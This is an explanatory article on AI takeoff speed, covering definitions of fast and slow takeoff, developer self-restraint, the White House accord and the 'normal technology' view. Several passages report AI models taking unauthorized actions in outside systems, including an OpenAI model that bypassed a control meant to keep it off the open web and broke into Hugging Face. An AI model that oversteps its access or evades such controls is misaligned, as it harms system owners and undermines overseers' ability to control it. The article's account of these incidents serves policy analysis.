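# Coordination and institutional safeguards for AI takeoff speed

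## Takeoff speed and the choice of safeguards

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff speed describes how long this transition lasts, from days or weeks if it is fast to years or decades if it is slow. Speed matters for policy because a company, a legislature and a group of negotiating governments need very different amounts of time to act. People also disagree about which of them should have the power to limit frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

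The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If each generation of models shortens the work of making the next, progress can accelerate without more human researchers. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of this process if nothing constrained it. Researchers disagree about how strong this feedback would be, and have tried to model and measure it.

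The word "superintelligence" now has a second meaning in official American usage. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. The order uses the existing US legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, and so includes spam filters. As Giella notes, the technology industry writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the president writes it as two capitalized words. Only the one-word form keeps the older, much narrower meaning.

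### When takeoff starts, how long it lasts, how smoothly it goes

Someone who says that AI is coming fast may mean that takeoff will begin soon, that it will be short once it begins, or that progress will jump instead of climbing steadily. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes the three. The field uses the word "timelines" for when takeoff will start. This doesn't determine how long takeoff will last, since one that starts in thirty years could be over in a month. CeSIA defines smoothness, or continuity, by whether an observer could have predicted the curve in advance. Very quick progress can therefore be smooth, and slow progress can include breakthroughs that nobody foresaw. CeSIA's historical examples are nuclear weapons, which brought a sudden jump in explosive power, and computer processors, which improved along a fairly steady trend.

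People who support "a slowdown" may want takeoff to start later or to last longer, and these goals can require different policies. A ban today on training more capable systems would postpone the start of takeoff but would not by itself make it last longer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the risk of catastrophe against the deaths that superintelligent medicine might prevent. Under many of his assumptions, he recommends reaching human-level AI quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. This pause would occur during takeoff and lengthen it.

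How smoothly AI progresses affects whether anyone can write a useful rule in advance. A law that applies above a certain level of measured capability works if danger rises with measured capability, but fails if a new training method produces a dangerous system below that level. CeSIA therefore expects regulation to be easier under continuous progress, while adding that "comparatively easier" does not mean easy.

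Confusing terminology makes these choices harder. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a LessWrong post, Raemon complains that researchers say "slow" when they mean smooth, and that policymakers will think this means they have more time. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, moderately capable AI already helps to build better AI, so the acceleration starts early. In a sharp one, developers do not seriously apply AI to AI research until near the end. Raemon proposes this mechanism without data to support it, but the argument is enough to show that a smooth takeoff would not necessarily leave plenty of time.

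### Definitions of speed

The simplest definitions use calendar time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure from when AI first comes near human level to when it far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas, or does almost all economically productive work. They call a transition fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives the three categories from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): minutes to days is fast, months or years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow. CeSIA counts improvement over "months or years" as slow. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, moderate for Bostrom and slow for CeSIA, so giving the number of months is safer than using any of these adjectives.

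The endpoints of a takeoff are also hard to define, because an AI system can be far above human level at one task and below it at another. A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, addresses this by measuring the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different kind of test, based on world economic output, in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. It is fast if the one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. The test depends only on the order of these doublings, so it doesn't specify how long takeoff lasts. Both kinds of takeoff end in faster growth than any living person has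 seen. A doubling in four years means average growth of about 19% a year, whereas at a more familiar 3%, doubling takes over twenty years. CeSIA reports that Christiano compares slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster.

Christiano illustrated this with an example in a discussion under the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can fully substitute for human workers, so that world output is the sum of human and AI output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, the figures are as follows.

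| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. In the four years before it, output grows from 101.2 to 200, which is just under double, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. This world therefore meets the test for a slow takeoff. Yet in year 2 AI accounts for only a tenth of output, and several countries have matched that year's growth rate in a good decade. Three years later the world economy is more than three and a half times as large. A legislature that waited for unprecedented economic statistics would get its first clear signal in year 3, two years before the end of the table.

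If AI output grows somewhat faster than threefold a year, the same simple model yields a fast takeoff, so the labels are less informative than they seem. Christiano first put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at 30%. In the discussion under the post, he raised it to 40–50%, with almost all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to scenarios in which the decisive change comes almost without warning. He also argued that complementarity would slow takeoff, because as long as AI needs people for some part of a job, output depends on both and cannot explode through AI alone.

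Christiano's essay has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress" because, in a slow takeoff, weaker AI has already transformed the economy by the time superintelligence arrives. This was the main disagreement when Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the essay. Yudkowsky, who has long argued that takeoff will be abrupt, thinks growth may stay ordinary until the very end. History gives his view little support on Christiano's test. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output going far back into prehistory for any doubling that was not preceded by another doubling in at most four times the period. They found two, both before 3,000 BC, and the older one roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture. However, the records for those millennia are thin, and a four-year doubling would also be unprecedented.

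It is uncertain how well economic output tracks AI progress. The post that prompted Christiano's example argues that AI could make gradual technical progress for years but barely affect GDP until it was close to transforming everything. One commenter on the post found it easy to imagine AI systems adding trillions of dollars well before superintelligence. If the post is right, a rule triggered by a set level of economic growth would take effect too late.

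*Redefining Fast Takeoff* also proposes an alternative to calendar time, measuring takeoff by how much useful safety work can be done during it. If AI tools made safety researchers productive enough, a takeoff lasting a few days might allow as much work as years do now, and could remain fully under control. This measure is reasonable for research but works poorly for law and diplomacy, where hearings, votes, ratifications and inspections depend on people reading, arguing and consenting, and where much of the delay is deliberate.

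### Four levels of safeguard

Limits on AI development can come from one actor's restraint, from joint voluntary commitments, from national law or from international agreement.

One actor's restraint is a limit that a person, company or state sets for itself and can drop without legal penalty. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing the company's progress sometimes means not training a model at all (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company can make or reverse such a decision without anyone else's consent.

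Joint voluntary commitments add publicity and some assurance that competitors have promised the same. One example is the accord that Trump and executives of six companies signed at the White House that week. Trump called it "morally binding", acknowledging that it has no legal force, although the text allows for its steps to become law later.

National law binds even companies that have made no voluntary commitments. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, does the same across its member states. CGTN (2026) contrasts the Act's binding rules for high-risk systems with the American reliance on voluntary commitments. But a developer can ignore such laws if it is outside the jurisdiction and has no customers there.

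International agreements can close that gap, but they vary widely in strength. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 does not limit anyone's AI development, while a treaty with inspectors and penalties would.

A rule is binding, whatever the number or rank of its signatories, if a party remains obligated after changing its mind, someone else can detect a breach, and the consequences outweigh what the party gains from it. A rule can also bind some people and leave others free. President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but it did not bind the next president, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Treaties, by contrast, bind states, which must then pass their own laws before any company has an obligation. No world police force enforces treaties, so their force depends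 on what the other parties can see and what they are prepared to do about it.

### What speed changes

The faster an AI takeoff is, the less people can notice, learn and negotiate during it, and the more safeguards they must have in place beforehand. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. Today, when developers find a jailbreak, they patch it in the next version. They could continue doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to fix every such vulnerability before deployment, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a patch was ready. Legislators could likewise amend a weak law after seeing it fail if they had years, but if they had only weeks, they would have to rely on existing laws, including any emergency powers and the pre-agreed events that trigger them.

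Cotton-Barratt and Ord give three reasons why a slow takeoff would go better. Safety researchers now work without knowing what form advanced AI will take, but in a slow takeoff they could study systems close to it. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps producing hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. Finally, competitors would have time to catch up, which would roughly preserve the existing balance of power and keep the outcome from depending on a single system.

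The second reason matters most to the argument and is the least secure. The figure of hundreds is a guess, and attention to powerful AI also attracts money for building more of it. Public concern does not reliably lead to safety work either. Much of the opposition that Rugaber and colleagues describe was to data centres in people's own communities. The third reason could both help and hinder an agreement, because there would be more time to negotiate but also more parties. CeSIA notes that a single developer far ahead of the rest would leave fewer actors who need to agree.

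Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude from these reasons that people should push towards a slow takeoff wherever they have any influence over it, but that most safety research today should prepare for a fast one. A fast takeoff would leave little time for further work, so early work has more marginal value in that case. Strategists who simply assume a fast takeoff still make a mistake, because their choices can change how likely it is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AI modelled on the brain. Such a system would be opaque and hard to control, which is bad if takeoff is fast, but its opacity might also hinder rapid self-improvement and so make a fast takeoff less likely.

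The safeguards that are quickest to adopt are also the easiest to abandon, while those that can bind an unwilling party take the longest to build. A short takeoff strengthens the case for relying on developers' restraint, because only their own staff could react within days. It also strengthens the opposing case for concluding a treaty early, because there would be no time to negotiate one later. A long takeoff makes the problem easier for everyone, but it also gives competition more time to weaken voluntary commitments.

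Those who rely on developers' restraint argue that developers see the dangers first and can act without waiting for permission. Gradualists expect AI to change society slowly enough for courts, regulators and professions to adapt. Supporters of national pacing laws want governments to limit the rate of advance, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not. Advocates of a binding treaty make the same argument about countries. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest, proposing a global ban on advanced AI, which Bostrom describes and opposes. The remaining camp would rather stay ahead of rivals or deter them than negotiate limits. Trump put this view bluntly when asked about cooperation with China: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

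## The case for relying on developers' own restraint

Developers of frontier models decide how thoroughly to test them, how closely to guard them and whether to hold one back. Supporters of developers' restraint believe that much of the danger depends on these decisions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, defends this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer built and how the developer tested them. He also argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company holds it back when something looks wrong.

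Amodei does not think restraint is enough and also wants legislation. He presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start on rules that would later bind everyone. The Trump administration relies more on restraint. In September 2026 Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). Company restraint can therefore lead to legislation or replace it, and evidence that it does one well does not show that it can do the other.

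### The race to the top

Competition gives companies a reason to cut precautions, because testing costs money and delays releases. Amodei agrees that this "race to the bottom" is real, but argues that market pressure can also spread good practices, which he calls a race to the top. It begins when one developer adopts a responsible practice and some job candidates choose that developer because of it. Amodei asks these candidates to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the press, and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organize it.

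Recruitment is only one route. Companies can also adopt safety techniques that a rival has published, and detailed public analyses of risk can help outsiders oversee the whole industry. Voluntary practice may also make legislation easier, because lawmakers can require what companies have already shown to be workable. Amodei stresses that the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

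His evidence is his own experience with thousands of recruits. His description of the mechanism includes no example of a practice that spread this way, and a rival that becomes "interested" in a practice has not yet adopted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that the signal may be unreliable. Candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture to get a job there, so they have a reason to praise its safety practices whatever attracted them. Rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

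Some practices probably spread this way more easily than others. A company can publish test results without giving up much, and recruits can see that it has done so. Slowing down is a much greater sacrifice, and it gives researchers who want to work with the most capable models a reason to join a rival that did not slow. Hiring and changing company policy also take months, so rivals could copy one another repeatedly in a takeoff lasting years, but in one lasting weeks they would have to rely on the practices they had at the start.

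Amodei concedes that the strategy contains a "real tension". A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that a company that is behind can still drive a race to the top, though less powerfully. On balance, he thinks Anthropic's six-year record justifies the strategy, and he says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to serve its mission. Whether the record justifies the strategy is hard to test, because doing so requires a comparison with an AI industry in which Anthropic never existed. Mowshowitz considers the record mixed, with some costly good decisions, some bad ones, and some that circumstances forced on the company.

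### What Anthropic has done on its own

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to The Next Web, the company called for a coordinated slowdown among frontier developers but did not commit to pausing alone. Within three months it did pause alone, suspending training of unreleased models for several weeks after reporting in late July that its models had taken unauthorized actions in outside systems during tests. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause.

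Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that during the pause, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, researchers who worked on pretraining (the initial and largest stage of training) turned to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. This condition is more informative than a date because it ties the end of the pause to a result. Anthropic wrote the criteria and judged whether its teams had met them.

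Anthropic's longer-lasting step is to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei committed the company to this in a September essay and confirmed in November that the work had begun. The evaluators are to verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the processes that produce them. Alignment means how far a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei regards such access as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, although access alone does not establish what evaluators can detect.

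On 30 November Amodei announced two steps that directly affect speed. First, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait gives researchers time to study a model before it contributes to its successor. Amodei acknowledges that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 days or more that he wants the law to require.

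A fixed wait slows development by a larger proportion when progress is faster. If a new frontier model arrived every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8%. If AI-run research shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it, and a company that kept to the rule would train about 13 successive generations in a year instead of 26. The wait would therefore slow Anthropic far more in a fast takeoff than it does today. That is when the wait would matter most, but also when Anthropic would have the strongest commercial reason to drop it, and no law would prevent that.

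Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from work on more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after dozens moved in recent months. The company also held back general releases of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and limited its own use of one frontier model pending more tests.

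Some results of this work can be counted. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and created computing clusters with tight access restrictions to make its models harder to steal. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) adds that staff are cleaning the training data and replacing outside software with their own. The number of fixes does not measure how many flaws remain, but a developer with no spare staff could not have made them, so the delay had some benefit.

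Amodei argues that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay looks smaller when compared with how much Anthropic's own progress has sped up. The nonprofit METR, which Anthropic had invited to review its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six months of work produces what used to take a year. That saves about 26 weeks, and the delay offsets six of those weeks. Anthropic has also continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

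Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the announcement, and ABC News reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that markets reward caution, but it does count against the assumption that they always punish it.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends a similar approach to six companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which also bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits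 itself to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
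4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to carry them out whether or not that happens.

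The four layers don't limit how fast a company may advance or specify a danger at which it must stop. Auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a developer could pass with weak controls that work as designed. The accord is therefore more a promise about management than about pace, although an honest audit could still give a board grounds to slow down.

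*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. It also notes that existing controls sometimes fail. An OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the open web. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording about hacking to a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about such incidents. For companies that already have these controls, the accord mainly adds the outside check and the line of reporting to the board.

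The accord came less than three weeks after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and he cites it as recommending similar steps across the industry. This looks like a race to the top, since a practice that one company adopted alone became, in looser form, a commitment by six. But the commitment came out of a presidential meeting at a time of public alarm about security failures, so it is little evidence of whether recruits and customers could have brought it about. The wording also does not require the daily access that Anthropic gives its evaluators, so an outside auditor who visits once a year would satisfy it.

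The participants disagree about what they signed. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reads this as a declaration that the job was done. Trump compared the document to a constitution. He argued for self-policing because models are very complex and hard for an outsider to inspect, while the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse them. That argument is stronger for crimes committed with AI than for a model that its own developer can't control.

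A voluntary accord can be faster than legislation or a treaty. Six companies could commit to audits without waiting for Congress to act or for China to accept an international agreement. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the proposals in an earlier congressional AI report "rendered obsolete" by technical change. Companies that meet regularly could revise their standards sooner than Congress. But nobody announced a penalty for breaking the promise. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the risks.

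### What individual employees can do

Restraint also depends on the people companies employ. An engineer can turn down a job, refuse a task, report a concern, resign, or sign a public statement such as the *Pacing the Frontier* open letter. The race to the top depends on these choices, because rivals copy a practice only if losing skilled people hurts them. Salaries suggest that it does, but they also make it expensive for employees to leave. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites Anthropic advertisements offering entry-level staff around $400,000, and packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for top engineers at its competitors.

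Resigning in public can draw attention that a private objection would not. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity, and within days Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said that development should slow. Huamani and Chan (2026) describe this sequence in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but they don't show that the resignation caused the statements, which also followed a summer of security incidents. Resigning also has a downside for safety, since the company loses someone who was worried and may hire someone who isn't.

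An employee who reports a concern internally stays at the company, but the report helps only if somebody with authority listens. Duball and Basu both cite a *New York Times* investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee could help in such a case, because the teams that run the controls would report to directors who do not manage the product. This would work only if the directors were actually independent and the teams were willing to contradict their own managers.

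Employees' bargaining power may also shrink as takeoff proceeds. METR's researchers believe AI accounts for much of Anthropic's faster development. If AI systems take over more of the research, a company will lose less when a researcher leaves, and its rivals will have less reason to copy whatever attracted that researcher. People who want to use this influence therefore have reason to do so early, particularly if they expect a fast takeoff.

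### Who sets the pace, and how high the standard is

Karpf, a critic who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but objects to the head of the leading company deciding how fast the whole industry should move. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, since they would make rivals adopt practices that Anthropic already has, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. OpenAI did postpone its own, and Altman said it would wait until the company could make confident safety decisions. However, Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time.

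Karpf's sharpest criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines, while evaluators at an AI company need its permission to be there. If the company's own backers pay them industry salaries, they are not independent, and if they earn a fifth as much as the employees they sit beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf expects their relationship with the company to be closer to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the energy company's fraud.

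Amodei has a partial answer, because he does not ask the public to trust the industry indefinitely. His November proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and would leave states free to pass stricter laws. This weakens Karpf's charge that he favours self-regulation, and would give evaluators the legal backing that bank supervisors have, but Anthropic would still benefit from turning its own habits into law. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules, which is close to Karpf's position. But defenders can also point out that Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, so for now companies set their own pace, whether or not they should. In the meantime, evaluators may still find problems even though Anthropic could dismiss them at any time.

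Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is concerned more with the level of the standard than with who sets it. He calls Anthropic's version of "the top" "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. In his view, the company is running one race towards better practices and another towards superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. If the practices that spread are not good enough, he thinks the industry will reach the dangerous point sooner and still be unprepared. Amodei admits that the race to the top can work even if the company is not in the lead, so Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic needs to lead when it could set an example from second place or a tie for first.

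Amodei replies that a leader has more influence, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The second point supports keeping some democratic developer ahead, but does not show that it has to be Anthropic. The underlying disagreement is about how much developers' care can reduce the risks. Amodei holds that the right choices can make them "very small", so each practice that rivals copy brings some benefit. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks that Amodei merely asserts the same for superintelligence. If controlling superintelligence requires methods that no company yet has, copying the best current practices across the industry would still leave every developer without those methods, and the time lost to faster competition would outweigh the benefit of copying. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop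 if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. The company would then be judging the evidence against its own business, an arrangement Karpf objects to.

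## The case for ordinary institutions and gradual adaptation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organizations change slowly however fast the technology improves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they dispute the view, which supporters and critics of developers' restraint mostly share, that events inside a few companies will decide how dangerous AI becomes. If change is that slow, courts, regulators, professions and firms will have time to adapt, as they did with electricity and the internet, and governments do not need a special regime for superintelligence.

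Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still consider it important. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they place their expectations for AI's effect on work towards the aggressive end of what economists predict, and they do not expect progress to stall. They told readers who came round to their view after a disappointing product release that those readers might have misunderstood it, since the argument concerns the delay between a capability and its effects. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not count against laws on the harms of present AI, such as deepfakes.

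### Why capabilities spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt the theory of how innovations spread to divide the path from research to social effect into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals start using the products, and finally organizations and laws change to take full advantage of them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the four stages with large language models, code editors built on them, people who make simple apps with AI, and "extreme personalization".

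Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes have serious consequences, because developers have to learn from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* makes this point by comparing Waymo's self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a chess program. After some twenty years of development, Waymo's cars still did not drive on freeways or in snow when the post appeared, because the company has to get feedback on the road and tests each stage in painstaking field trials. AlphaZero could get all its feedback inside a computer, and it became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself. If most useful abilities are more like driving than chess, slow adoption will also slow invention, because researchers will be waiting for results from real use.

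Individuals then have to find a use for the product and change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and delays in adoption can end suddenly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Much of the obstacle seems to have been that users had to choose the model themselves.

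Redesigning products cannot remove the delays of the last stage, in which many people have to change together. Narayanan gives the example of factory electrification. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the whole building around electric power. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck, because earlier software has already captured the easy gains. In competitive fields such as law, the gains can also cancel out because each side uses them to do more against the other.

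The economy has so far behaved as they predicted. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts this half of their case, citing average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. But these statistics do not rule out an abrupt change, because growth also looks ordinary at first in Christiano's example of a slow takeoff.

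### What the 2026 essay grants

Critics often respond to the position Narayanan and Kapoor held in 2025, when they barely mentioned recursive self-improvement and thought the field was nowhere near it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede considerably more in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organization called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They also take the automation of AI research seriously enough to make measuring it the first item on their agenda.

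Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They place themselves on a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies score high only on the first measure. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities because they too assume that superintelligence would remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues also object to treating existing professions and rules as fixed and expecting technology to fit around them, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example.

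The "missing quadrant" that Kapoor and colleagues describe takes both seriously. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast might say that superintelligence will soon cure most diseases, and a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the bottleneck, then ask whether regulators could safely make trials faster, for instance by allowing more testing by computer simulation. They therefore do not regard delay as good in itself. The reforms they want would also make slow diffusion a less dependable protection by removing some of the delays.

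Kapoor and colleagues argue that most tests of automated research use tasks whose results a computer can easily check, and that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their own first test, frontier AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This result is direct evidence about whether AI could replace a whole research team, but it is less informative about partial automation. Much of the work of improving a model consists of changes that developers can score automatically, for example by how well the model predicts text. AI could speed up this work a great deal before it could write an acceptable paper. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is necessary because such results quickly go out of date.

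### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety. He points out that new models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers did not foresee, and thinks this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), calls an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every such measure, but they want stronger justification for the more extraordinary ones.

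Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue against nonproliferation, which tries to stop dangerous AI from spreading by controlling who can build or obtain it. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and sometimes military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the basic techniques are public, rival states can match the most advanced models within months, and companies release open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure that cannot keep dangerous abilities scarce for long.

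A government that insisted on scarcity would therefore have to keep tightening its rules by licensing models, restricting open-weight releases, controlling access to models hosted on company servers, and perhaps limiting where researchers may work. It would then have reason to seek similar powers over each new technology with dangerous uses. Kapoor and Narayanan cite American precedents for such overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The government also imposed export controls on encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, before courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

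This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on who may build AI to concentrate power, leaving the most capable systems with a few licensed companies and the officials who license them. They are most concerned about people using AI to dominate or exploit others, and would often make powerful AI more widely available to prevent this. Antitrust law offers another ordinary remedy. In a talk called *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzan Ali of Vanderbilt University notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the cloud computing market. He proposes rules against discriminating between customers and, if necessary, breaking up the companies' businesses. He compares this to how states and Congress regulated the prices of railroads that controlled the transport of coal.

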